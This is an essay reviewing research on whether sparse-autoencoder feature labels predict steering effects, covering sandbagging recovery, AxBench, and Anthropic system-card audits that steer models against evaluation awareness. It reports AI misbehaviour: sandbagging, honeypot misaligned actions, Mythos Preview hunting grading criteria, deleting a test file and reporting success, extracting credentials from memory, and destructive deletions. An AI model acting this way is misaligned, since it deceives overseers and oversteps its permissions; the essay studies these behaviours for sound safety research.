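Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) examined whether the contexts in which a feature is active are enough to predict its effects. The researchers took 29 features related to social bias and politics from Claude 3 Sonnet and ran every evaluation on each one. One evaluation covered nine kinds of social bias, and another used multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration. Two tests of general and medical knowledge measured how much steering damaged the model. At steering strengths between −5 and 5, the damage was small for all 29 features. Beyond that range, accuracy fell sharply.

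Within that range, these were some of the changes:

| Label of the steered feature | What the researchers measured | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias | up 10% |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias | up 13% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers | up 50% |
| Left-wing political ideologies | Anti-abortion answers | down 47% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-immigration answers | up 21.6% |
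| The feature about immigration | Anti-immigration answers | 3.9% |

On abortion, both labels predicted the direction of the change. The "gender bias awareness" label identified the correct subject, but turning the feature up increased the measured bias, even though someone who saw that label in a steering vector would probably find it reassuring. Anthropic suggests that the model may have overemphasised gender in its answers. It also points out that automatic labels describe the topic of the texts that activate a feature and don't necessarily show whether the feature increases or decreases anything.

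Steering with the feature changed age bias more than gender bias, although the feature isn't necessarily active in contexts about age. A few surprising changes could be noise, because 29 features and 11 kinds of bias make 319 combinations, and the researchers estimated each answer from ten samples. One plausible explanation for the immigration result is that opposition to abortion and opposition to immigration often go together in political writing. A reader might have predicted that result from knowledge of politics, but not from the label.

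Off-target effects don't show that a feature is impure either, because changing the prompt instead of steering produced comparable side effects in Anthropic's preliminary experiments on the two political topics. Some side effects of steering were beneficial. Turning up features labelled "Neutrality and Impartiality" and "Multiple perspectives and balance" tended to reduce all nine kinds of social bias, and the second did so without lowering accuracy on the bias test.

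Steering refusal has similar side effects. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found features that mediate refusal and used them to make a model more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. The steered model did worse on several benchmarks, even on safe questions with no apparent connection to refusal. Researchers have also found that steering with harmless-looking features can weaken a model's safety behaviour.

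### An emoticon feature and hidden ability

A model is sandbagging if it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3.3 70B with features related to evaluations and partly uncovered abilities it was hiding. This result doesn't by itself show that the features' labels correctly identified features involved in sandbagging.

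A related test by some of the same researchers makes that less certain. They used a prompt to make the model underperform on 1,000 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. They then steered with 15 features picked by hand from an automatically labelled list, and measured how much of the lost accuracy came back:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{steered accuracy} - 15.6\%}{58.6\% - 15.6\%}$$

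Some features with labels about evaluation or sandbagging recovered part of it. A feature for Japanese emoticons did too, and the researchers could not say why. Some features that should have helped, such as one about emphasising accuracy and truthfulness, had no significant effect at any strength.

One possible explanation is that almost any disturbance helps. Earlier studies had restored hidden ability by adding random noise to a model's weights or activations. Disturbance can also raise the score without restoring any ability, because the questions have four options and random guessing scores 25%, which is better than the sandbagging model. A feature that only made the model guess at random would get a recovery of 9.4 / 43, or about 22%. Control vectors would show how much of the recovery depends on steering with a particular feature.

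### Label scores and steering across 90 dictionaries

If accurate labels went with predictable steering, dictionaries with better label scores should also be better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested this by training 90 SAEs on three small open models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. The label score came from a judge that predicted which held-out texts would activate a feature. The steering score came from AxBench, a 2025 benchmark in which a judge model reads each steered answer and rates it 0, 1 or 2 on how well it includes the concept ($C$), follows the instruction ($I$) and reads as fluent text ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

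$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

A zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero.

Wang and colleagues checked, for every pair of dictionaries, whether the one with the better label score also had the better steering score. Kendall's rank correlation, roughly the share of pairs in the same order on both scores minus the share in opposite orders, was 0.298. Ignoring ties, this puts about 65% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest dictionaries (0.54) and disappeared in those with hundreds of active features per token.

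This is modest evidence in favour of labels, but it concerns whole dictionaries, and an auditor normally has one dictionary and wants to know which of its labels to believe. The scoring method may also produce part of the correlation. The judge checks for the concept the label names, so a wrong label can lower both scores even if the feature steers well towards something else. On the other hand, each steering score used only ten instructions, half of them to choose the steering strength, and the noise from such a small sample tends to hide a real relationship.

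When Wang and colleagues kept only features with a large effect on the model's predictions, the correlation fell to about zero and was sometimes negative. They conclude that for the most effective features, interpretability is irrelevant at best. This conclusion may be too strong, because their second analysis relates label scores to the improvement from selection, and a dictionary that already steered well has less room to improve.

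### One feature in many contexts

Even within a dictionary, a label can only predict the effect of a feature if the effect is reasonably consistent. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured this directly in Gemma 2 2B. They removed one active feature at a time and recorded how the model's scores for every possible next token changed. Repeating this in $n$ contexts gave a set of changes $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_n$ for each feature, and the average similarity between them is

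$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k)$$

A value near 1 means that removing the feature always pushes the output in the same direction.

Features with a single consistent direction were rare. The researchers found three among 239 features involved in operations on the prompt, such as copying an earlier word or applying a made-up rule, and 25 among 10,632 features selected for facts about which country a city is in. Another 19% of these factual features had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over a few directions.

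The effects could be large even when they were inconsistent. In a task where the model had to find certain words in the prompt and output their label, removing nine features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine randomly chosen features that were similarly active left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

As Hoang and colleagues argue, this is a problem for steering with fixed vectors, but what it implies for labels is less clear. A feature that helps the model copy will favour "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Those two changes have little in common as directions, yet the label *copies an earlier word* would predict both. This explanation fits the factual features less well. Removing a feature for France might make other countries more likely in one sentence and change the expected language in another, so an auditor could not tell which effect to expect even from an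 accurate label. The experiment also removed features at their natural strength, whereas steering often adds a large amount of a feature to texts where it was inactive, so the results for steering could be more or less uniform.

### Turning the strength up

The effect should at least grow as the steering gets stronger. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) checked this in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, using two small Gemma 3 models and multiple-choice questions from eight datasets. They selected 55 features whose activity predicted wrong answers, after screening out many that mostly tracked formatting or the order of the options. They did not use labels to choose the features, so the study tests whether a feature's activity predicts its effect, which is the assumption behind most labels.

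For each feature and question, they increased the feature's activation by one, two and four standard deviations. They measured the change in the margin, which is the gap between the model's score for the right answer and its score for the best wrong one. The size of the change rose at each step in 51.8% of the selected feature-question pairs, compared with 46.6% for randomly chosen active features. If strength made no difference, three measurements would come out in rising order one time in six, or 17%. Strength therefore matters, but in about half of cases the effect did not rise steadily with it. On average, the change grew from 0.164 to 0.268 as the strength quadrupled.

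The selected features had somewhat more influence than random ones when Nourbakhsh and colleagues intervened on the question or the answer options. The average change in margin was 0.187 for selected features and 0.146 for random ones, and the interventions corrected 0.189% and 0.058% of wrong answers, respectively. At the final token of the prompt, the random features had the larger effect. The direction of the effect was also unstable when the researchers reworded the prompt or reordered the options, which is a more serious problem for predicting behaviour. Across the interventions on questions and options, the selected features turned 35 wrong answers into right ones and 36 right answers into wrong ones.

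### AxBench and a reply to it

AxBench gave SAE features a poor reputation for steering. It concluded that even simple baselines outperform them, and that asking for the concept in the prompt works much better. Jørgensen and Hansen, who took their labels from the tags on Stack Exchange posts, wrote their paper as a partial rebuttal.

With their labels, features for several forums steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as AxBench's reference result for LoRA, a form of retraining that takes little compute. Prompting still worked better. They also tested 100 random features with Neuronpedia's automatic labels, and these did about as badly as AxBench had reported. AxBench's poor result therefore reflects its use of typical features with typical labels, rather than simply an error in the benchmark.

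For an auditor, the most interesting result is that the features steered nearly as well without the filter for likely steering effect. That filter was Arad and colleagues' output score, which measures a feature's effect on the model's predictions. So in this setting, knowing when a feature is active was a good guide to what it does.

This evidence has limits. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned two important settings using steering results, though performance held up on a layer and forums not used for tuning. The same approach did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well. Topics such as baseball or China are also an easy case, because the natural response to a topic is to write about it.

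### Choosing features by what they do

Another response is to select features by their effects instead of their activity. Computing the output score takes one pass through the model and no texts about the concept. Wang and colleagues instead measure how much turning up a feature changes the concentration of probability on the most likely next tokens. Selecting features by this measure improved steering scores by 52.52% on average compared with selecting by the output score. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found, across several methods and tasks, that picking the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it.

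Wang and colleagues' measure shows that a feature has an effect, but not what the effect is. When the labels in a decomposition look unremarkable, an auditor could use the measure to find the influential features and test those first.

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, predict a feature's influence without running the model, from how crowded its surroundings in the dictionary are. They compare this crowding with the smallest steering strength that raises the rate of refusals by ten percentage points. Features with many similar neighbours tended to need less strength, with a rank correlation as strong as −0.55 in Gemma 2 9B but only between −0.16 and −0.27 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3 8B, crowding did not predict which of the responding features needed less strength.

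A likely reason is that steering with a crowded feature also pushes its neighbours, because their decoder vectors overlap. Khan and colleagues found that the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as aligned with refusal as the neighbours of hard-to-steer features. So when a feature labelled *refusal* steers well, some of the effect may come from features with other labels. Pushing neighbours could also cause off-target effects, which the researchers left for later work. They tested only features that had already passed a check for affecting the output.

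### Why the studies disagree

Feature selection probably explains much of the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen compared random features with features their method selected, using the Neuronpedia labels for both. The selected features steered better even without the output filter, so the improvement did not come only from better wording. Some features have a clear trigger and a matching effect, and people who look for them can find them. An auditor has to take whatever features the decomposition returns, so the disappointing results for random features may be closer to what to expect in an audit.

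The choice of label also affects steering scores. Of AxBench's three ratings, only the concept rating depends on the label. Features scored well below prompting on that rating with Neuronpedia labels, but most of the gap disappeared with tags. A tag such as "baseball" helps because it is short and names something easy to recognise in a text. Prompting also scored better overall with the tags, perhaps because simple labels are easier for the model to follow.

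Steering strength also matters. AxBench used one strength for all features, while Jørgensen and Hansen picked the best of 20 for each feature and checked the choice on separate instructions. Theirs is a fairer test of the features, since Khan and colleagues found that the strength needed for the same effect varied from 2 to 10 within one dictionary. But the steering vector sets the strength of each of its components, and a label that correctly predicts a feature's effect at its best strength may be wrong at a third or three times that strength.

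The studies also use different measures of success. In one of Jørgensen and Hansen's examples, someone asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, and the model, steered with a "China" feature, recommended the sights of Beijing. This answer scored zero on AxBench because it ignored the question, but an auditor would treat it as strong evidence for the label. In another example, a "cavalry" feature led the model to write about a horse being ready to eat, and the judge gave no credit for the concept.

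A more serious gap in the opposite direction is that AxBench provides no evidence about most of the side effects an auditor would worry about. It can support the claim that steering with a feature will do Y, and its ratings of fluency and instruction-following catch general damage. But when a model steered with an "alcohol" feature correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly, its score of 1.5 out of 2 would not show whether it had also become more likely to lie or to refuse.

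### Labels written from effects

If a feature's activity is an unreliable guide to its effects, an explainer can write the label from the effects instead. For example, an output-centric description may start from the tokens that become more likely when the feature is turned up. Hiramatsu and colleagues labelled features from steered output, and so did *Many Are My Names*. The latter kept a feature only if its effect was consistent in at least two of six groups of texts.

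Some of the resulting labels are quite different from what someone reading the activating passages would write. One feature is active when a user asks for a story, but turning it up makes the model describe how the story should be written instead of writing it. Another 11 features make writing more vivid when turned up. Turning them down makes the model sound like a chat assistant, even in the middle of a role-play, though most of these features are almost never active in ordinary assistant replies. Steering vectors often contain negative amounts of features, and activity labels are little help in predicting what those negative amounts do.

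The judge read the texts fairly accurately. On 191 of them, it found 98% of the effects a person had found, and the person agreed with 90% of the effects it reported. The consistency rule was much easier to pass than it looks. When the researchers put random directions through the steering test, 50 for each of three layers, 72%, 60% and 40% passed. Of the random directions that passed, 69% to 85% had no clear effect across most of the groups, compared with 21% to 26% of the real features. None of the random directions produced the assistant-like effects that are the paper's main focus.

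So a consistent effect doesn't show that a feature is special, but an auditor making an effect claim may not need the feature to be special. If steering with a random direction reliably makes a model's writing melancholy, then *melancholy* correctly describes what steering with it does, at that strength and on those prompts.

The main weakness of such labels is that they are based only on those prompts. In this case, there were 12 prompts about the assistant's identity, role-play and storytelling, and each feature was steered at twice its peak activation. This is a sensible way to study personas, but it could give the label *gritty tone* to a feature that made the model more willing to help with a cyberattack.

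## Labels in published safety audits of steering vectors

A steering vector can pass its makers' tests for the wrong reason if the texts used to build it differ in something other than the intended concept. For example, in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) found that their vector seemed to repair a model's reasoning but mostly changed which answer the model gave.

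### A reasoning vector that only changed the answer

The task was to decide whether one statement follows from another (entailment) or contradicts it. "Bob is a friend of Alice" follows from "Alice is a friend of Bob", while "Alice is married to Alice" contradicts "Alice is married to Bob". Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, answered "entailment" almost every time, so it got nearly all the entailments right and missed all 4,957 contradictions.

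Yuan and Vlachos built a vector from the difference between the model's average activations on items it got right and items it got wrong. When they added the vector at a late layer on only the contradiction items, accuracy on those items rose to 100%. But a model that always answers "contradiction" would get the same score. The items the model had got right were nearly all entailments, and those it had got wrong were nearly all contradictions, so the vector could separate the two answers without containing anything about good reasoning.

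To check this, they steered the model on 500 entailment items. A real repair should have left accuracy on these unchanged, but it fell from 99.6% to 40.4% because the model now called 298 of them contradictions. Two other results support the same diagnosis. On three other reasoning tests, raising the model's score for the answer word gave the same accuracy as the vector. Steering only at the token where the model states its answer produced the full improvement, while steering only during the reasoning before it produced none.

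The paper says that no steering strength fixes the contradictions without damaging the entailments, but its table shows accuracy at 100% for strengths of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, collapsing only at 1.5 and above. The printed formula also subtracts mostly contradiction items from mostly entailment items, which should push the model towards "entailment" if anything. The diagnosis is therefore best supported at the strength the researchers used.

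Random control vectors of the same length left the answers unchanged, while the real vector flipped them. This shows that the vector's direction matters, but not that it is the direction its makers wanted. A control vector made from shuffled data was more informative, because it flipped the answers just as well as the real one. Yuan and Vlachos explain that the shuffled vector still lined up with the difference between the two answers.

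Feature labels might not have helped either. Nobody decomposed this vector, but if its largest feature had been labeled *contradiction*, an auditor would probably have taken that as confirmation. The feature might instead be active when the model is about to write the word "contradiction" and have no role in detecting contradictions.

### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from suspecting a test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses labels in a higher-stakes argument. During safety tests, the model often said that the scenario looked like a test. If it behaved well only because of this "evaluation awareness", the tests would overstate how safely it behaves in ordinary use. Anthropic therefore steered against directions that might represent this awareness and measured whether the model behaved worse.

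There were 14 directions, ten of them SAE features:

| Source | Directions |
|---|---|
| Features that became more active on safety tests during training | *Rationalism and AI safety*; *machine-generated text*; *fake or suspicious content*; and one for fictional content |
| Features found by other methods | *Living in a simulation or dream*; *lessons or tests from fate or God*; and four about fantasy, fiction or imagination |
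| Pairs of contrasting prompts | Fictional or real scenario; hypothetical or current situation; testing or conversation; testing or no statement |

Most of the labels in Anthropic's dictionary were automatic, but people had overwritten the labels of all four features in the first row. The researchers found the six features in the second row by "ad-hoc methods", which included looking for features that were active when the model voiced suspicion and features whose decoder vectors aligned with the contrast vectors. They computed each contrast vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", by subtracting the activations at the last token of one prompt from those of the other.

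The main experiment used 100 "honeypots", invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, the model could delete incriminating files before a compliance scan. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more than 80% of the time and never took a misaligned action. Steering against each of the 14 directions significantly reduced voiced suspicion. Steering against some directions also produced misaligned actions, at rates of up to 8–9%, though the rate was 5% or less for most directions and zero for some.

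Anthropic steered with ten random SAE features as controls. These reduced voiced suspicion less than the awareness directions did and produced no misaligned actions. The highest rate of misaligned actions with the awareness directions was still below the roughly 11% for the older Claude Sonnet 4 without steering.

The 8–9% is the largest result among 14 directions, and the researchers tuned the steering strength to make effects as visible as possible without making the model incoherent. It therefore does not estimate how often the model would misbehave if it never suspected a test.

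### Did the awareness vectors also contain ethics?

Anthropic considered whether its vectors might "inadvertently bundle" awareness with alignment. For example, a vector could be the average of one direction for suspecting a test and another for behaving ethically. Steering against it would then weaken both, and the model might behave worse even if its awareness had never influenced its behaviour.

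Anthropic could not rule this out but thought it less likely, because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour and the feature visualisations don't suggest that the features directly encode alignment or ethics. Anthropic was using the labels and visualisations to support an absence claim.

The wording of the prompts is weak evidence of what a contrast vector contains, because the vector contains whatever differs between the two sets of activations, whether or not the prompts mention it. The "unsafe" vectors that Hiramatsu and colleagues decomposed contained refusal, although the positive examples were unsafe responses. A model might likewise represent caution whenever a prompt mentions testing, perhaps because it was trained on many texts about AI systems being tested for bad behaviour. The vector for testing against no statement is especially hard to interpret, because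 one prompt has a sentence about evaluating the assistant's behaviour and the other has nothing in its place, so the vector contains anything that sentence adds.

The visualisations show passages that strongly activate a feature and tokens that it directly promotes. They are decent evidence that the features relate to fakery or fiction, but they don't show that ethics is missing, and some suggest that it is present. *Fake or suspicious content* promotes the token "fraud", and *rationalism and AI safety* activates on discussions of AI safety, many of which are presumably about whether AI systems behave well. *Lessons or tests from fate or God* could easily involve moral tests.

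Steering against *fake or suspicious content* might therefore make the model worse at noticing wrongdoing, whether or not it suspects a test. That would fit the results of Anthropic's second experiment, in which another model conducted longer conversations based on 50 auditing prompts. This feature was one of at least two directions that increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. Mostly, the model went along with harmful instructions more often, and it did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

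Anthropic also ranked features by how much their activity on the honeypots grew during training. *Fake or suspicious content* ranked first and *AI refusal and cautious response language* second. Suspicion and caution thus grew together on these prompts, and bundling is most likely when that happens. Steering against the refusal feature at the same strength would have been a useful comparison. If it had produced the same misaligned actions without reducing suspicion much, the case for awareness as the cause would be weaker.

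### What the random features could and couldn't rule out

The ten random features are a useful check on whether any sufficiently strong steering would make the model misbehave. But a random feature is unlikely to contain either awareness or ethics, so its failure to cause misbehaviour is little evidence about whether a steering vector bundles the two.

The random-feature controls also match only some of the vectors in length. Anthropic gave the random features the same length as the ten chosen features, but it multiplied the contrast vectors by a common coefficient, so their lengths still differed. A longer contrast vector would change the model's activations more than a shorter one, and possibly more than any of the controls.

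Ten controls are also too few for a small p-value, and the absence of misaligned actions among them doesn't rule out that some random features could cause such actions. If a quarter of all random features could, a sample of ten would still contain none of them about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06).

Some of the agreement is weaker evidence because of how the researchers chose the features. If a contrast vector contains ethics, a feature chosen for aligning with that vector may contain it too, so the two are not independent evidence. Features chosen because they were active when the model voiced suspicion have a similar problem. The model rarely misbehaved after voicing suspicion, so those passages probably also contain a lot of ethical reasoning. The four features from the training comparison are better evidence because their selection didn't depend on the contrast vectors.

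In a set of scenarios about financial crime, the model voiced suspicion only 10% of the time and never misbehaved, even under steering. This counts against the idea that the vectors mainly remove ethics, because steering would then be expected to cause at least some misbehaviour. However, the awareness explanation does not easily account for the results in scenarios about sabotaging research. The model voiced suspicion in all 50 of these, yet steering produced only one or a few misaligned actions, while Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in more than 40%. Anthropic takes both results as signs that much of the model's good behaviour is genuine.

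Anthropic also analyzed 1,000 responses generated without steering by an earlier version of the model. After excluding responses that voiced suspicion, it found that the activity of the four main features weakly predicted which of the rest were misaligned. This test avoids the artificial effects of steering, but a feature that combined awareness with ethics could produce the same correlation.

Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness, that the mechanism is unknown, and that researchers need more systematic ways to set the steering strength. It also suggests that suspecting a test might remind the model of its ethical principles. In that case, a vector containing only evaluation awareness would still weaken ethical behaviour in the later layers, and even perfect labels for the vector would not reveal this.

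### An awareness vector that reduced refusals

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, looked for bundling directly in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. They first built a steering vector from 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Like most of Anthropic's pairs, these examples don't mention ethics or refusal. The researchers then steered the model away from the evaluation side on two sets of harmful requests:

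| Test | Measure | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Refusals | 0.310 | 0.231 |
| AgentHarm | Voiced suspicion of a test | 0.140 | 0.110 |
| SorryBench | Refusals | 0.594 | 0.517 |
| SorryBench | Voiced suspicion of a test | 0.092 | 0.035 |

On AgentHarm, refusals fell by 7.9 percentage points (p < 0.0001). Voiced suspicion fell by 3 points, which could have been chance (p = 0.073). Even if each lost expression of suspicion had led to one fewer refusal, that would explain less than half of the fall in refusals. On SorryBench, refusals fell by 7.7 points and voiced suspicion by 5.7, so reduced suspicion could explain more of the effect there. On both benchmarks, the rest could come from suspicion that the model didn't voice, or from refusal content in the vector itself.

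Feng and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by studying individual neurons instead of the steering vector. They looked for neurons whose activity differed most between sentences expressing suspicion and other sentences in the same reasoning. Holding 5,000 of these neurons at their average activity nearly eliminated expressions of suspicion, while doing the same to random neurons had little effect. Interventions on 5,000 or more neurons also reduced refusals, even in responses that had never contained expressions of suspicion.

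They then repeated the intervention while protecting refusal. Let $o$ be the original output of one of the model's neuron layers, $\Delta$ the change that the intervention makes to it, and $\hat r$ a direction of length one that separates prompts the model refuses from prompts it answers. The protected output is

$$u = o + \Delta - (\hat r \cdot \Delta)\,\hat r$$

The last term removes the part of the change that lies along the refusal direction. Protecting this direction restored about half of the lost refusals, while voiced suspicion stayed low. If the neurons affected refusal only through awareness, protecting it should have made little difference.

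With 20,000 neurons, refusals on SorryBench fell by 9.3 points. Feng and colleagues attribute 48% of the drop to the refusal direction and at most 5% to the missing text about tests. The rest could come from unvoiced awareness or from other changes inside the model. The intervals are wide (31% to 64% for the refusal direction), but they exclude zero with 10,000 neurons or more.

A label would probably have left out much of this. Only 111 of the 30,000 neurons in the largest set wrote strongly along the refusal direction. That is about four times as many as in random sets from the same layers, but well under 1%, so someone who read a sample of the labels could easily conclude that the set was about tests. One of the neurons most active during suspicion, however, promotes tokens such as "refuse" and "avoid".

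The refusal direction may also contain some awareness of being tested. It comes from prompts in five collections made largely for safety testing, and the prompts that the model refuses may look more like tests than the ones it answers. Protecting the refusal direction could therefore protect some of that awareness too. Feng and colleagues applied this method to neurons, not to their steering vector, and refusing a harmful request is different from deciding whether to delete incriminating files.

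The study makes it hard to rule out refusal in Anthropic's vectors just because their labels are neutral, though it doesn't show that the vectors contained refusal. Anthropic could run a similar test by removing a refusal direction from each of the 14 vectors and steering again. If the misaligned actions remained, that would be better evidence that they didn't depend on refusal than any label could provide.

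### How Anthropic's method changed in later audits

Like the Sonnet 4.5 card from two months earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 includes an experiment on inhibiting evaluation awareness. It also has a section on the model's "internal conflation of roleplay with deception", an overlap that could mislead anyone who takes a *deception* label literally.

Steering Claude Opus 4.6 against awareness of being tested modestly increased its cooperation with harmful system prompts and misuse, with limited effects on other tests. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi discusses two readings. The model might be more willing to help with misuse in realistic conditions than the tests suggest. Alternatively, suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, so the same suspicion would also protect it in real use. According to the post, the steering reduced voiced suspicion but had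 little effect on unvoiced suspicion. A small change in behaviour is therefore hard to interpret, because the model may have kept much of the awareness the researchers wanted to remove.

By April 2026, Anthropic had changed both its vectors and its controls. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes three awareness vectors, each built from paired prompts that an automated pipeline generated. Using many pairs reduces the influence of any one sentence's wording, but it can't remove a difference that all the pairs share. The researchers also put the vectors on a common scale and used a fixed strength of 0.1, roughly the highest that kept strange outputs negligible.

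The controls were also contrast vectors, made from pairs of sentences with similar structure but no connection to alignment, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. They match the awareness vectors better than the random SAE features in the Sonnet 4.5 audit matched the contrast vectors there. But a vector about trains differs from one about AI tests in many ways besides evaluation awareness. A stricter control would contrast two situations where an AI agent makes a serious decision and neither is a test.

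Anthropic also can't use its earlier defence for one of the three vectors. That vector contrasts prompts about an agent that behaves differently when observed with prompts about one that doesn't, so the contrast could well involve good and bad behaviour.

The results were again modest. Steering against the awareness vectors mainly increased cooperation with human misuse, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, even with steering. The steered model behaved better than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic says these results are in line with previous models.

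The same audit compared another contrast vector, used to detect awareness by scoring activations instead of to steer, with an activation verbalizer used for the same purpose. The two methods agreed only weakly, and Anthropic calls the vector's scores somewhat noisy. It is therefore risky to assume that a vector contains awareness and little else just because its prompts were about tests.

### How Mythos Preview's features got their concepts

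In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, researchers looked for interesting features and then read their labels. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic mostly started from a list of concepts, such as deception, reward hacking and distress, generated contrasting prompts for each, and looked for features that matched. A feature chosen this way has to respond to texts about the concept, which is better evidence than a label based only on its strongest activations. The researchers also added some features they had noticed while reading individual transcripts.

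The auditors used the features to search training transcripts for signs of trouble. They flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation reached the top 1% of a reference set. Some ordinary transcripts will pass this threshold. With 20 unrelated features, about 18% would pass at least one, since 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18. A Claude-based pipeline therefore grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People reviewed the most concerning remaining groups.

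Reviewers can sensibly use imperfect labels to choose which transcripts to read, because a wrong label wastes some of their time but they can still see what the model did. In one case, a *strategic manipulation* feature became active while the model searched the file system for grading criteria, which it eventually found. The transcript shows this behaviour, so the finding doesn't depend on the label.

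Some interpretations go beyond the evidence in the transcript. In another case, the model had to delete files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. A feature labelled *guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing* was active as it planned this workaround. Anthropic treats the activation as a sign that the model represented the workaround as morally wrong. That may be right, but the feature could also respond to apologies, or to admitting that a task can't be done as requested. Someone could check by measuring the feature's activation on harmless workarounds and on ordinary apologies.

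The audit also shows that an SAE dictionary can miss a relevant concept. Mythos Preview broke a test while fixing a program, deleted the test file, and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader on about 10% of the tokens, but no SAE feature specifically indicated awareness of one. Anthropic suspects that its dictionary was too small to include such a feature. The verbalizer's references to a grader could partly be guesses, because the instructions mentioned rewards. Still, an auditor with only the SAE labels might have wrongly concluded that thoughts about grading played no part.

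### Features that can encourage or prevent the same action

Anthropic could also test directly with Mythos Preview whether labels predict behaviour. In one session, the model lacked the credentials to sign a code change. It searched the computer for them and eventually tried to extract them from another program's memory. A feature labelled *unsafe and risky code* was active at several points during the session.

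Turning this feature up at moderate strengths made the search less likely, contrary to what one might expect from the label, because the model more often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. Turning the feature down also reduced the search, because the model no longer considered looking through memory and worked on the task by ordinary means.

In other settings, a moderate increase in such a feature made the bad action more common, and a larger increase made it rarer. Anthropic suggests that the features represent both the forbidden action and a negative judgement of it. A small push brings the action to mind, while a large one also triggers refusal. An invented example shows how the two effects can combine:

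| Steering strength | Model considers the action | Refuses after considering it | Takes the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| Moderate | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| High | 80% | 90% | 8% |

The last column is the share of cases in which the model considers the action and doesn't refuse. Both underlying effects grow steadily with strength, but the action first becomes more common and then much rarer. An auditor would call the feature dangerous after testing only the moderate strength, but protective after testing only the high strength.

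Anthropic also supported the negative judgement by comparing the *unsafe and risky code* feature with its vectors for emotions. The ten closest were all negative and intense, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". But their cosine similarity with the feature was only about 0.13, so each accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length. The refusals are better evidence for Anthropic's explanation, because they show what the model does when someone turns the feature up.

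The label *unsafe and risky code*, like *gender bias awareness* in Anthropic's earlier experiment, can accurately describe a feature without indicating the direction of its effect. A steering test can establish the direction, but the result may not hold for the next version of the model. Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during the later stages of training.

### Do emotion vectors represent emotions?

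Anthropic also steered Mythos Preview with emotion vectors to find out what makes the model take destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. The researchers built the vectors from stories, using the method of Sofroniew and colleagues. They cut off real coding sessions just before a destructive action and let the model continue many times with different vectors added.

Vectors for positive emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Vectors for frustration, paranoia, and personality traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" had the opposite effect. Even without steering, positive emotion vectors were more active just before destructive actions than before harmless pauses for thought in similar sessions. Anthropic suggests that negative emotions may lead the model to stop and think, as they sometimes do in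 people.

The agreement between the two experiments is good evidence that these directions are related to destructive behaviour, but much weaker evidence that they represent emotions. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts*, argues that the directions may instead track the kind of situation the model is in. People use emotional words to describe situations, so the two occur together in the model's training text.

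The disagreement follows naturally from how the vectors are made. In stories, desperate characters have usually run out of options. If the stories for "desperate" differ from the others in both respects, the vector is roughly

$$v_{\text{desperate}} \approx a\, w_{\text{desperation}} + b\, w_{\text{no options left}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the average differences in each property. The label *desperate* is then true of the stories whatever the sizes of $a$ and $b$. Sofroniew and colleagues had warned of such confounds, but Peiris thinks they understated the problem, because any method that starts from a list of human emotions will find directions that correlate with them.

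Some of Anthropic's results are easier to explain in terms of situations. The vectors for paranoia, an emotion, and perfectionism, a personality trait, both made the model more careful. Peiris suggests that both put it in a situation that calls for caution. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose while Mythos Preview repeatedly failed at a task and fell once the model found a way to cheat. The fall could mean that the model felt something like relief, or only that it was no longer stuck.

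In one of these episodes, the model was trying to prove something unprovable. As it confidently presented an incorrect proof, vectors for hope and satisfaction became more active. Peiris considers this odd if the vectors represent emotions, because the model had achieved nothing. But people are often satisfied with incorrect proofs, so the example doesn't strongly favour either explanation.

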